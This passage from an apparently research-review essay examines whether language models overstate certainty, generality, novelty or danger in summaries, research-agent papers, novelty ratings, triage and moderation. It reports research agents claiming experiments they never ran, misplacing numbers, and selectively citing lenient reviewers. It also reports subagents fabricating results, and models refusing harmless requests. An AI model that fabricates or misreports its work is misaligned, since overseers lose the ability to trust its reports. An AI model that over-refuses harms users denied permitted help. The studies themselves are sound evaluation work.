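A tendency toward moderate wording could produce some of this, because a heavily hedged sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the most hedged quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty in 50 to 75 percent of the most hedged findings and lowered it in 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones.

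Equal group sizes don't guarantee that findings have equal room to become more or less certain, though. In the examples from the certainty ranking, the most certain findings score about 20 times higher than the middling ones, and the most hedged score about 100 times lower. Stronger evidence is that Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite made around 20 percent of the already certain findings even more certain, which a pull toward the middle can't explain.

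Some of the lean might also come from the judge. When the team rescored the paraphrases of scientific findings with an older text classifier, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and GPT-5.4-nano was again the exception. The two scorers gave different results for Llama 3.3 on X-ray reports, where the classifier scored most changes as increases in certainty.

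### Shorter text

A model that shortens a sentence might drop hedges such as "may" or "the evidence suggests" just to save space. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain, but writing for a newspaper still raised certainty after the team's regression controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the choice of model.

They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length. In the news task, about 45 to 55 percent of these still sounded more certain than the source for several models, so shortening can't fully explain the news result. It may explain more of the result in other tasks, because whether these similar-length rewrites sounded more or less certain varied a lot between models and tasks.

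The length analysis covers single sentences, but the most lopsided results come from whole abstracts. When the five models paraphrased 500 abstracts or summarised each in one sentence, they raised the certainty of individual claims 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. A one-sentence summary leaves little room for hedges, so compression could matter much more for abstracts than for single sentences. The team has also not checked the version of the judge used on abstracts against human raters.

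### Repetition, settings and prompts

Certainty can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The share of sentences that became less certain barely changed. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per word, which left more for later rewrites to weaken, but the team didn't test whether this caused the difference.

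Models normally choose each word with some randomness. When Belem and colleagues made them always choose the most likely word, the models changed the certainty of findings more often, mostly by raising it. This is further evidence that the lean isn't noise. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, however, setting the randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent. The two studies used different models and scales, so these results don't support reducing randomness as a general remedy.

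Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve the meaning and not to invent anything, which reduced the number of changes but did not remove the lean. Adding an instruction to preserve the degree of certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40 percent of the rewrites still differed from their sources. Because the increases and decreases offset each other, a user who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

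### How models read general claims

Changing "was" to "is" matters only if readers interpret the two differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic claim, in the past tense or with a hedge, and participants rated on a five-point scale how widely it applied.

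Across all participants, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points, so it is somewhat justified to count a change of tense as broadening. Psychologists rated the generic claims 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The past tense also lowered the models' ratings less than laypeople's.

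There is no correct answer to how widely "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applies, so these differences in interpretation don't count as errors in either direction. They could still mislead people. A scientist may intend a generic claim more narrowly than a model interprets it, and a layperson reading the model's summary may not notice the change.

The participants also picked the wording they thought best for a statistically significant, medium-sized treatment effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "This study suggests", so not all models prefer unhedged wording.

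### Training on scientific text

Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared seven models that had been further trained on scientific papers with the general models they were built from, using 200-word paragraphs that each model wrote from memory. The scientific models sounded slightly more certain overall (0.15 standard deviations), although the extra training might be expected to make them more cautious. Yet they assigned lower probabilities to their own words.

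This is weak evidence that scientific training causes overclaiming. Two of the seven scientific models sounded less certain than their general counterparts, and three assigned higher probabilities to their words. The average certainty scores all fell between 4.7 and 5.0 on a six-point scale. The scores came from a text classifier by Pei and Jurgens. Belem and colleagues tested related classifiers by the same researchers, and most had little or no positive correlation with human judgments. A model writing from memory has no source to distort, so the result may not apply to summaries.

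### Compared with human reporting

People inflate findings too, in around 30 percent of cases according to earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues, but the figure depends on what the researchers count. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues found in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) that 21 percent of journals' press releases about correlational research made stronger causal claims than the article, as did 38 percent of news stories. Bratton and colleagues found rates of 27 percent for university press releases from 2014 and 2015 and 49 percent for the news.

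Exaggeration also tended to carry over from press releases to news stories. In Bratton and colleagues' data, 82 percent of news stories exaggerated the causal claim if the press release had done so, compared with 16 percent if it hadn't. A model that summarises a news story may therefore start from an exaggerated claim.

These studies counted only exaggerations, so they can't show whether understatements were as common. Wührl and colleagues recorded both. News stories and tweets raised the certainty of about 33 percent of findings and, since certainty changed in 60 percent, must have lowered it in about 27 percent. This lean toward certainty is much weaker than the one most of Belem and colleagues' models showed. The lean toward generality was clearer, with news stories more general than the paper in 42.5 percent of cases and less general in 28.5 percent.

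The models' 75 percent and the human 30 percent are not comparable because the scoring differed. Belem and colleagues' judge found a change in certainty in only 23.9 percent of human-written news sentences from the same collection that Wührl and colleagues used. Wührl and colleagues' raters scored each text separately and often disagreed, so two texts could get different labels even if they expressed the same certainty.

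By the judge's count, the models changed certainty about two to three times as often as journalists did. This comparison is biased in the journalists' favour, because the team kept only news sentences that closely matched the original finding but did not filter the models' rewrites in this way.

### When a stronger claim is more dramatic

Together these studies show that many models, though not all, tend to make research findings sound more certain and general when they restate them. This makes a finding more dramatic only if it was already dramatic. Removing the "could" from an X-ray report that a shadow could be early pneumonia makes the report more alarming. But dropping the limits from a trial that found a drug safe makes the result more reassuring. In another of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, the finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats became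 a general statement that it doesn't increase them.

Neither they nor Belem and colleagues sorted the findings by how alarming or novel they were. This would be an easy next step, because both teams have published their data. If models strengthen worrying and comforting findings equally often, readers will be too sure of both, but the errors won't lean toward alarm overall. If models strengthen worrying findings more often, that would be direct evidence for the hypothesis.

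*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial answer. It had four older, mostly small models summarise 1,000 news interviews, and classified each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Between 12 and 16 percent of the summaries were more positive than the interview, and 10 or 11 percent were more negative. These results give no support to a lean toward alarm. They don't establish a lean toward good news either, because the balance depends partly on how many interviews were negative to start with. In summaries of product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

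## Research agents' findings and judgements of novelty

A research agent is a language model that runs analyses or experiments and writes up what it finds. Its claims are harder to check than those in a summary, because checkers have only the agent's own data, code and logs to work from and must redo part of the work. Teams that have checked such claims usually recorded whether a claim was wrong, but not whether the error made the finding more or less dramatic.

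In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system, also called Kosmos, that takes a dataset and a broad question, works for up to 12 hours and writes three or four reports. They asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had relied on. The scientists judged 85.5 percent of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate, 82.1 percent of those based on the literature, and 57.9 percent of those that combined the two into an interpretation. These percentages fit 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements, which makes 21 errors.

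These error rates don't show which way the errors leaned. The scientists could mark a statement only as "supported" or "refuted", and a refuted statement may have claimed an effect that isn't there or denied one that is. Even if the directions were known, 21 errors would reveal only a very strong lean, because a sign test would need a split of at least 16 to 5 to be significant. The interpretations leave the most room for exaggeration, since they go beyond any single result, but only eight were wrong. The 57.9 percent figure is also rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 77 percent.

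In one of the paper's examples, Kosmos does err in a particular direction, towards too much certainty, but the error doesn't make its finding more alarming or more novel. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The human researchers who collected the data had reached the same conclusion. Kosmos also tried to rule out the alternative that the cells were making new nucleotides from scratch. That would have required measurements over time, and the dataset covered only a single point in time, so Mitchener and colleagues don't treat this part as settled.

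### Wrong explanations and misplaced numbers

Two studies from 2026 sorted agents' errors by type. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave agents a simulated light detector buried in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that works is the share of an event's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 metres, this share averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

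Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the task 20 times, with four prompts, and two other models attempted it eight times between them. In 7 of the 28 attempts, the agent's data supported its result, but its explanation either contradicted the data or covered conditions the agent had never tested.

Three of the five agents that got no hints made the same mistake. They measured the share of photons arriving in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration, found it higher for electrons, and concluded that electrons give off a sharper burst of early light. But electron events contain far more photons, so a few late photons lengthen the event and most of the light falls in its first quarter. The difference had vanished by 25 metres.

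Eulig has a category for agents that claimed too much but none for agents that claimed too little, though the same experiment included some. Another five agents followed a set procedure and all measured early light, but four of them used windows of 5 nanoseconds or longer, which blur the signal. Those four saw only a weak difference and dropped the measure, so they missed a real difference. A count that included them would look less one-sided.

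Agents could also be sceptical. Five of them received a prompt with a false claim about early light, and all five rejected the claim after looking at the data. One then defended a different measure by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table showed 6.7 nanoseconds.

The second study, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), examines the numbers in agents' papers. The papers came from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. A model judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers as honest accounts of the work. The benchmark's creators attributed most of the 114 failures to claims of work the agent had never done, or to numbers that contradicted its records. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported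 numbers did exist in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Criteria meant to catch outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, were almost never met.

The distinction matters when checking such a paper, because searching the files for a reported number would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misplaced numbers. The failure rate also depends on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, a second model judge passed twice as many as the first.

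The labels give the type of each error but not whether it makes the paper's results look better. Misplaced numbers are unusually easy to score for direction, though, because the right number is often in the files too. Suppose a paper reports that a new method scored 91 percent, but the files show that 91 came from another dataset and the correct figure was 88. The signed error is +3 points. If the paper also reports 80 percent for the older method when the correct figure was 84, that error also makes the new method look better, even though the number is too low. The scorer should therefore compare the claimed improvement with the true one. Here the claimed improvement is 11 points and the true one is 4, so the error is +7. If agents misread their own files without bias, about half of such errors should shrink the improvement.

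There is some evidence that automated review can favour papers with more invented content. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built an agent that starts from a published paper, revises the method until it beats the original, and writes up the result. They had it write 18 papers, scored them with a model trained to review research, and then compared the papers with the code and results. For one of the three starting papers, they chose a draft that had scored 6 out of 10. Drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50 contained more made-up numbers and claims, but an automated pipeline choosing by score would have kept one of those instead. These are only a handful of drafts from one system, so they don't show how often this happens.

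An invented experiment doesn't always make a paper more dramatic. If an agent describes a robustness check it never ran, the conclusion looks better supported than it is, which is an error on the certainty scale. Whether the invented check also makes the paper seem more alarming or novel depends on the conclusion it was supposed to support.

### Agents that dropped their exciting claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a Princeton-led team, provides the clearest evidence against a lean toward dramatic conclusions in research agents. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded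 the results. The team calls this setup a *shadow evaluation*. Both agents' papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs show that both agents started with claims that would have appealed to readers, tested them, and gave them up for negative results, although 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the experiment that the agents would cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate their results. The subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

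The first question was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt. The agent had planned to show that training a model in certain traits would carry over to behaviour it hadn't been trained on. When an early test found no such effect, the agent dropped the claim and used its computing budget to show that the negative result held for other models. It later reported that a comparison with a rival method had overturned its own main finding.

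The second question was how to detect when a table of data has drifted away from the kind of data a model can handle. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this general conclusion "a huge leap".

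This is overclaiming toward a dull conclusion. A test on a small dataset will often fail to show an effect that exists. Suppose all six approaches worked, but each test had only a 20 percent chance of showing it. If the tests were independent, all six would still fail about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). With an 80 percent chance each, six failures would be almost impossible. The agent's tests were weak because they used small or artificial data, so the failures showed little more than that these particular attempts didn't work.

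The paper's main error is therefore upward on the report's certainty scale. Novelty is harder to score. The claim that "no such detector can exist" is sweeping and so arguably dramatic, but a working detector would have been bigger news. According to the agent's own reviewing tool, the result "largely confirms an existing prior", meaning that it was roughly what people in the field already expected.

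The agents also wrote cautiously. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections later raised by human graders, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged". Evidently, agents can hedge nearly every sentence of a paper and still draw too strong a conclusion from its failures. Both agents did present their own work favorably in one respect. The most lenient of their reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned this in their final reports, although the other tools had been much harsher.

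Two papers can't establish a general tendency. The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also reported a negative result, but if positive and negative papers were equally likely, all three would be negative one time in eight. The set-up may also have pushed the agents toward negative results. They had to submit a paper even if they had nothing to report, so once their ideas had failed, a negative paper was the easiest one left to write. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers. An agent's instructions also matter a great deal, since the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues told to find something compelling mostly led with significant results.

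### Judging novelty at each level

If a model overrates the novelty of ideas, an agent that relies on it, or a person reading the agent's report, could pursue work that others have already done. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them based on language models, and found that only 38 percent reported any method of checking novelty.

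The test by Schopf and Färber, described earlier, shows how such judgements go wrong. Seven models, all now old, received each research idea with summaries of related papers and rated it from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The correct answers came from peer reviews of conference submissions. None of the models correctly identified any idea at level 1, and they mostly answered 3 or 4.

Some of this is probably inflation, but a judge that avoids both ends of the scale will also fail on every idea at level 1. Separating the two explanations requires looking at the whole test, which contains 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas at levels 1 to 5, with an average level of 3.21. A judge that gave every idea the same level without reading it would seem to exaggerate novelty if that level were 4 (a mean signed error of +0.79) and to understate it if the level were 3 (−0.21).

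The table shows the signed error at each level for these two judges and three others, all invented.

| Invented judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All 277 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.21 |
| Always answers 4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.79 |
| Moves every idea one level toward 3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.14 |
| Moves every idea one level toward 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.46 |
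| Rates every idea one level too high, up to 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.88 |

All five judges overrate the novelty of ideas at levels 1 and 2, which could happen either because a judge inflates every score or because it avoids extreme scores. Errors at levels 4 and 5 can distinguish the two. A judge that inflates every score will rate many level-4 ideas as 5s and get the level-5 ideas right, while a judge that avoids extremes will rate the level-5 ideas too low. A study of novelty judgements should therefore report the signed error at every true level.

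Schopf and Färber report how large the models' errors were, but not whether the ratings were too high or too low. They also give an F1 score from 0 to 100 for each novelty level, which combines the share of ideas at that level that the model identified with the share of its answers at that level that were right. At level 5, five of the seven models scored 0 and the other two scored about 5. Since the models mostly answered 3 or 4, most of their errors on the most novel ideas must have been underestimates, so they weren't simply inflating every rating.

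Llama 3.3 70B almost certainly gave nearly every idea a 4. Its F1 was 45.0 at level 4, 2.2 at level 3 and 0 at every other level, and answering 4 every time would have earned 45.2 at level 4 and 0 elsewhere. Its mean signed error must therefore have been close to +0.8. Whether to call this inflation or a fixed habit is partly a question of wording, but anyone using the model to screen ideas would have been told that almost all of them were novel.

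All seven models also did worse than if they had always answered 3. Their scores were off by 0.93 to 1.04 levels on average, compared with 0.86 for always answering 3. Their written reasons were much better than their scores. The models mentioned 86 to 90 percent of the points that reviewers had made about an idea's overlap with earlier work, and few of their arguments lacked support in the material they had read.

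Some of the apparent inflation may come from the answer key. The reviewers had rated "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance", so an idea that was new but unimportant could get a low score. Schopf and Färber averaged these ratings, divided the averages into five bands, and attached the descriptions afterwards. Reviewers rated the ideas in the lowest band very poorly, but that isn't quite the same as finding that every aspect "already exists in prior work", which is the band's description. A model that followed the description literally would have good reason to give some of those ideas a 2 or a 3.

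### A pull to the middle in newer models

*Think-Probe-Respond* gave six newer models the same test and described their fault as a bias toward "medium novel" answers. At least five of them never correctly identified an idea at either end of the scale.

Models seem to favour different middle scores. Always answering 3 would earn an F1 of 47.8 at level 3. GPT-5.4 scored 48.3 at level 3 and 24.3 at level 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.2 and 19.5. This suggests that both answered 3 more often than 4, which would put their average signed error near zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.8 at level 3 and 42.9 at level 4, which suggests that it favours 4. If so, avoiding extreme scores inflates Gemini's ratings on average but leaves the other two models' ratings nearly balanced. Even the models with the smallest errors, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, were off by about 0.8 levels on average, barely better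 than always answering 3.

The study also tests whether a model's internal state contains a better judgement than the one it writes down. The team let open models reason about an idea, then trained a simple classifier to predict the human rating from the model's internal activity at the end of the reasoning. They then inserted the classifier's prediction and let the model write its answer. Across nine models, the F1 score, averaged over the five levels, was 22 percent higher than with the best alternative method. The answers also covered the scale better, although the three Qwen3 models still never got a level-1 idea right.

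The team thinks the models assess an idea's novelty fairly well but then give a safe answer instead. The evidence is modest. The improved scores are still only 20 to 25 out of 100, and because the classifier was trained on about 1,100 human ratings, some of the improvement may come from learning how these particular reviewers used the scale. Fine-tuned models had the same ratings and did worse, which counts against that explanation. But in four of the nine models, a classifier trained on the internal activity at the very start of the reasoning did about as well as one trained on the activity at the end. In those models, the useful information seems to have come from reading the idea rather than from the reasoning that followed.

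An overseer learns little from a judge's middle ratings. If a model rates nearly every idea a 3 or a 4, a rating of "somewhat novel" hardly changes the odds that the idea is old.

### Ideas written by models

Inflation looks more likely when the idea comes from a model. In the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues, described earlier, two model judges tended to prefer GPT-5.5's research questions to those in published papers, while two experts preferred the human questions. The team calls this a "novelty mirage".

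The winner's curse could explain part of the mirage. GPT-5.5 wrote five questions for each human one, and the comparison used the best of the five. If a judge rated all six questions equally good on average but its scores varied at random, one of the model's five would come first five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82 percent of the 50 pairs, so noise alone could produce that figure. DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question less often, in 52 percent of pairs, but it also declared many ties.

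Over the whole benchmark, Gemini rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the human one 79 percent of the time. The figure was only 40 percent for the much smaller Qwen3 30B, which also had five tries. So Gemini's scores reflected something in GPT-5.5's questions that the experts didn't value as highly. The human questions were also hard to beat, because the team had drawn them from highly cited papers. A fairer test of the judges would pick one of the model's five questions at random.

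The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. Gemini's ratings agreed when it was asked about this directly. It rated how tightly each question was bound to its source on a scale from 0 to 3, and even the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.35, compared with 0.47 for the human questions. Using the broadest of five favours GPT-5.5, so the true gap is probably larger. Gemini evidently didn't deduct much for narrowness when it scored novelty, which suggests asking about the two separately.

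Automatically measuring how far the questions were from earlier work would not have helped. According to two programs that compare texts, the human questions were slightly *closer* in meaning to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were. A question can use different words and still be a small variation on earlier work.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* avoids the best-of-five problem by pairing each human idea with a single generated one. The human ideas came from well-rated conference papers whose reviewers had praised their originality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the other ideas given only the research area. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had misjudged, without knowing where the ideas came from. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ones novel.

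Judges that compared two ideas side by side generally did worse when the weaker idea was AI-generated than when it came from a rejected human paper, which fits the mirage. However, the main measure counts a tie as a failure, and some judges tied about twice as often on pairs with a generated idea, so part of the drop comes from ties rather than from a preference for the generated text.

The judges did not have this problem when they saw one idea at a time and decided whether it was novel. On a score that weights novel and not-novel ideas equally, four of the six did better when the weak ideas were generated than when they were human, and the other two did about the same. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 with generated ideas and 80.5 with human ones. Sinhahajari and colleagues found a similar contrast. Both of their judges scored GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the human one in 27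 percent of cases when they rated each question alone, and in 49 percent when they rated the questions together. Generated ideas seem to get better ratings when judges see them next to human ones. Neither study establishes why, but a cautious user can have a judge rate ideas both alone and in pairs and check whether the verdicts agree.

The wording of the prompt may even change which way a model's errors lean. The standard instructions in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* included a warning not to give credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. Removing it raised GPT-5.4's score on single human ideas from 66.6 to 76.6 but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9. Without the warning, a judge is presumably more generous. If so, GPT-5.4 had been too strict with the original prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 became too lenient with the new one. That would mean one prompt can produce errors in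 opposite directions in two models, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

Giving the judge related papers to read doesn't reliably correct a lean either. The team examined ten ideas that the judge assessed correctly without the papers but incorrectly with them. In one case, the judge had agreed with the reviewers that combining two concepts was novel, but after reading a separate paper on each concept it dismissed the idea as a simple combination. In another, it had recognised an idea as an assembly of known parts, but called it novel after seeing that none of the five retrieved papers closely matched it.

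## Judgements of danger and decisions to act

If models overestimate danger, they should raise false alarms more readily than they miss real threats. Several studies from 2026 count the two errors separately. They cover medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), labelling harmful language, finding software flaws and refusing harmless requests. Models lean toward false alarms in some of these tasks and toward missed threats in others, and the lean sometimes changes when the same model is asked about the same cases in a different way.

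Judging a danger is also different from acting on it. A model may overrate a threat and still advise waiting, or judge it correctly and overreact.

### The tests and their error rates

Three of the tests concern triage. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 rate the urgency of 10,030 real emergency visits on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and compared its ratings with those nurses had recorded. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 527 cases with a clear right answer on a four-level scale, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department now". The models answered each case both as a multiple-choice question and in an ordinary conversation, and a model judge rated the urgency of the conversational advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues,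 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on the same four levels, using 60 written cases in 16 versions each.

Two papers cover harmful language. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing tests into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) audited three small models on tweets. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) had six leading models judge whether each of 150 pieces of code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 freely downloadable models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones.

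The table gives rates in percent. In the rows marked "all cases", both rates are shares of the whole test. In the other rows, false alarms are a share of the harmless items and misses are a share of the harmful or urgent ones.

| Task | Model | False alarms | Misses | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency visits (all cases) | GPT-5.2 | 29 | 13 | Heerschap and colleagues |
| Triage, multiple choice (all cases) | GPT-5.4 | 14 | 9 | Linzmayer and colleagues |
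| Triage, conversation (all cases) | GPT-5.4 | 5 | 18 | Linzmayer and colleagues |
| Triage, multiple choice (all cases) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 7 | Linzmayer and colleagues |
| Triage, conversation (all cases) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 26 | Linzmayer and colleagues |
| Triage, non-urgent cases and emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 65 | 52 | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| Harmful content | Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 8 | Hu |
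| Harmful content | OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 54 | Hu |
| Harmful content | GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 19 | Hu |
| Hate speech | Mistral 7B | 60 | 5 | Kotte |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 7 | Kotte |
| Hate speech | Zephyr 7B | 24 | 32 | Kotte |
| Offensive language | Mistral 7B | 17 | 31 | Kotte |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 26 | Kotte |
| Offensive language | Zephyr 7B | 3 | 73 | Kotte |
| Software vulnerabilities | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 8 | Dahiya and colleagues |
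| Refusals | Llama 3 8B | 11 | 0.3 | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Refusals | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3 | 30 | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Refusals | Airavata 7B | 41 | 12 | Al Hasan and Biswas |

### Medical triage

GPT-5.2 rated more than twice as many emergency visits too urgent as not urgent enough, but the direction of its errors depended on how ill the patient was. It placed 67 percent of level 1 patients (the most urgent) too low, nearly always at level 2. The published rates imply that it placed between 29 and 37 percent of all other patients too high. Much of this looks like a tendency to choose level 2. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that five other models also underused level 1. Gemini 3 Flash assigned it to 1.6 percent of patients, though 16.8 percent belonged there.

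Heerschap and colleagues also tested a tool in which a statistical model fitted to the same visits chose the level. It rated 27 percent of the visits too urgent and 30 percent not urgent enough, so the records themselves don't force errors toward greater urgency. Some of the ratings counted as GPT-5.2's errors may not be errors, though, because the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs and the model could not. The test also provides almost no evidence about minor complaints, since the hospital admitted every patient in it and only 43 were at levels 4 or 5.

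ChatGPT Health's errors also tended toward the middle levels of urgency. It was right for 93 and 77 percent of the cases at the two middle levels, but rated 65 percent of the non-urgent cases too urgent and 52 percent of the emergencies not urgent enough. The 52 percent figure attracted attention, but it comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 wrong answers. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the service never rated a case too low. OpenAI replied that the study doesn't reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse, a news site for health professionals.

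The way a question is asked can reverse the lean. In AcuityBench's multiple-choice format, 9 of the 12 models overrated urgency more often than they underrated it. In conversation, all 12 underrated it more often. Half of the cases were emergencies, which a model can only underrate, so the raw figures make the models look more reassuring than they are. When each error rate includes only the cases where that error was possible, GPT-5.4 overrated urgency in 28 percent of cases and underrated it in 10 percent in multiple choice, compared with 10 and 21 percent in conversation. By this measure, all 12 models still leaned toward underrating urgency in conversation, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost balanced.

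Linzmayer and colleagues describe a common pattern behind the change. A model would respond to an emergency with mild advice first, such as contacting a doctor, and only later mention the signs that call for an ambulance or a hospital. The model may have identified the danger but communicated it weakly, so a frightened person who stops reading early could still miss the warning.

Conversation doesn't always make the advice milder. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier test of an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right in 0 to 24 percent of multiple-choice attempts but in every free-text attempt. Two Claude models did not do worse on multiple choice. Triage error rates therefore depend on both the model and the question format.

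Relying on the model's judgement of urgency may contribute to these errors. *ALLMTS* (2026) reran two older triage methods with GPT-5.2 on 50 cases. One method rated 20 percent of cases too urgent and 10 percent not urgent enough, while the other rated 24 percent too urgent and 18 percent not urgent enough. A new method that used external rules made only one error, rating a case not urgent enough.

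It's also debatable whether over-triage counts as exaggeration. Clinicians who are unsure between two urgency levels conventionally choose the higher one, because a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary visit. A model that has learned this convention may estimate the danger correctly but have a low threshold for treating a case as urgent.

### Harmful language

Llama 3.1 8B could barely tell harmful items from benign ones in Hu's test, with a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.4 by the formula given earlier. It flagged nearly everything, including 85 percent of the benign items, which makes it look extremely alarmist. OLMo 2 was better at telling them apart (d′ of about 1.2) and leaned heavily toward not flagging items. For example, it did not flag the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is hostile but contains no slur.

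The newer GPT-5.4-mini's miss rate on harmful items was twice its false-alarm rate on benign ones. Four models built for moderation each raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, but two of them missed many of the harmful items (35 percent for Llama Guard 3 and 50 percent for ShieldGemma). ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, which explains some of its misses.

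A model's lean can come partly from the layout of the question. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the direction of the errors reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and test, all four involving Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. When Hu reworded the instructions, the direction stayed the same in 11 of 12.

Kotte's audit shows that judging models by a single task can mislead. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 73 percent of the offensive tweets and falsely flagged only 3 percent of the others. Mistral and Qwen also missed a larger share than they falsely flagged on this task. They were alarmist only about hate speech, where they showed the reverse pattern and falsely flagged more than half of the harmless tweets.

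Zephyr labelled 43.0 percent of the tweets as hate speech, which matched the correct share only because its false alarms and misses happened to be equal in number.

When Kotte also added language about safety and avoiding harm to the prompt, all three models labelled slightly fewer tweets as hate speech, although one might expect such language to make them more alarmist. Mistral's estimate fell from 75 to 70 percent, still far above the true figure. All three models are small and old, and they differ in too many ways to show which part of their training determined the direction of their errors.

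Models may make different errors in other languages. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), models labelling Bengali social media posts missed 80 percent of the hateful ones on average, often because they fell back on a default label. The figure is rough because it is based on only 46 hateful posts, but it's hard to reconcile with a general tendency to see too much hatred.

### Software vulnerabilities

The strongest evidence that models lean toward alarm comes from code. Dahiya and colleagues tested six leading models, and each flagged between 15 and 46 percent of the safe code as vulnerable. The published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply 31 false alarms and 6 misses. About half the samples were vulnerable, so an excess of safe samples doesn't explain the difference. A detection counted only if the model also named the right type of flaw, so outright misses may have been even rarer.

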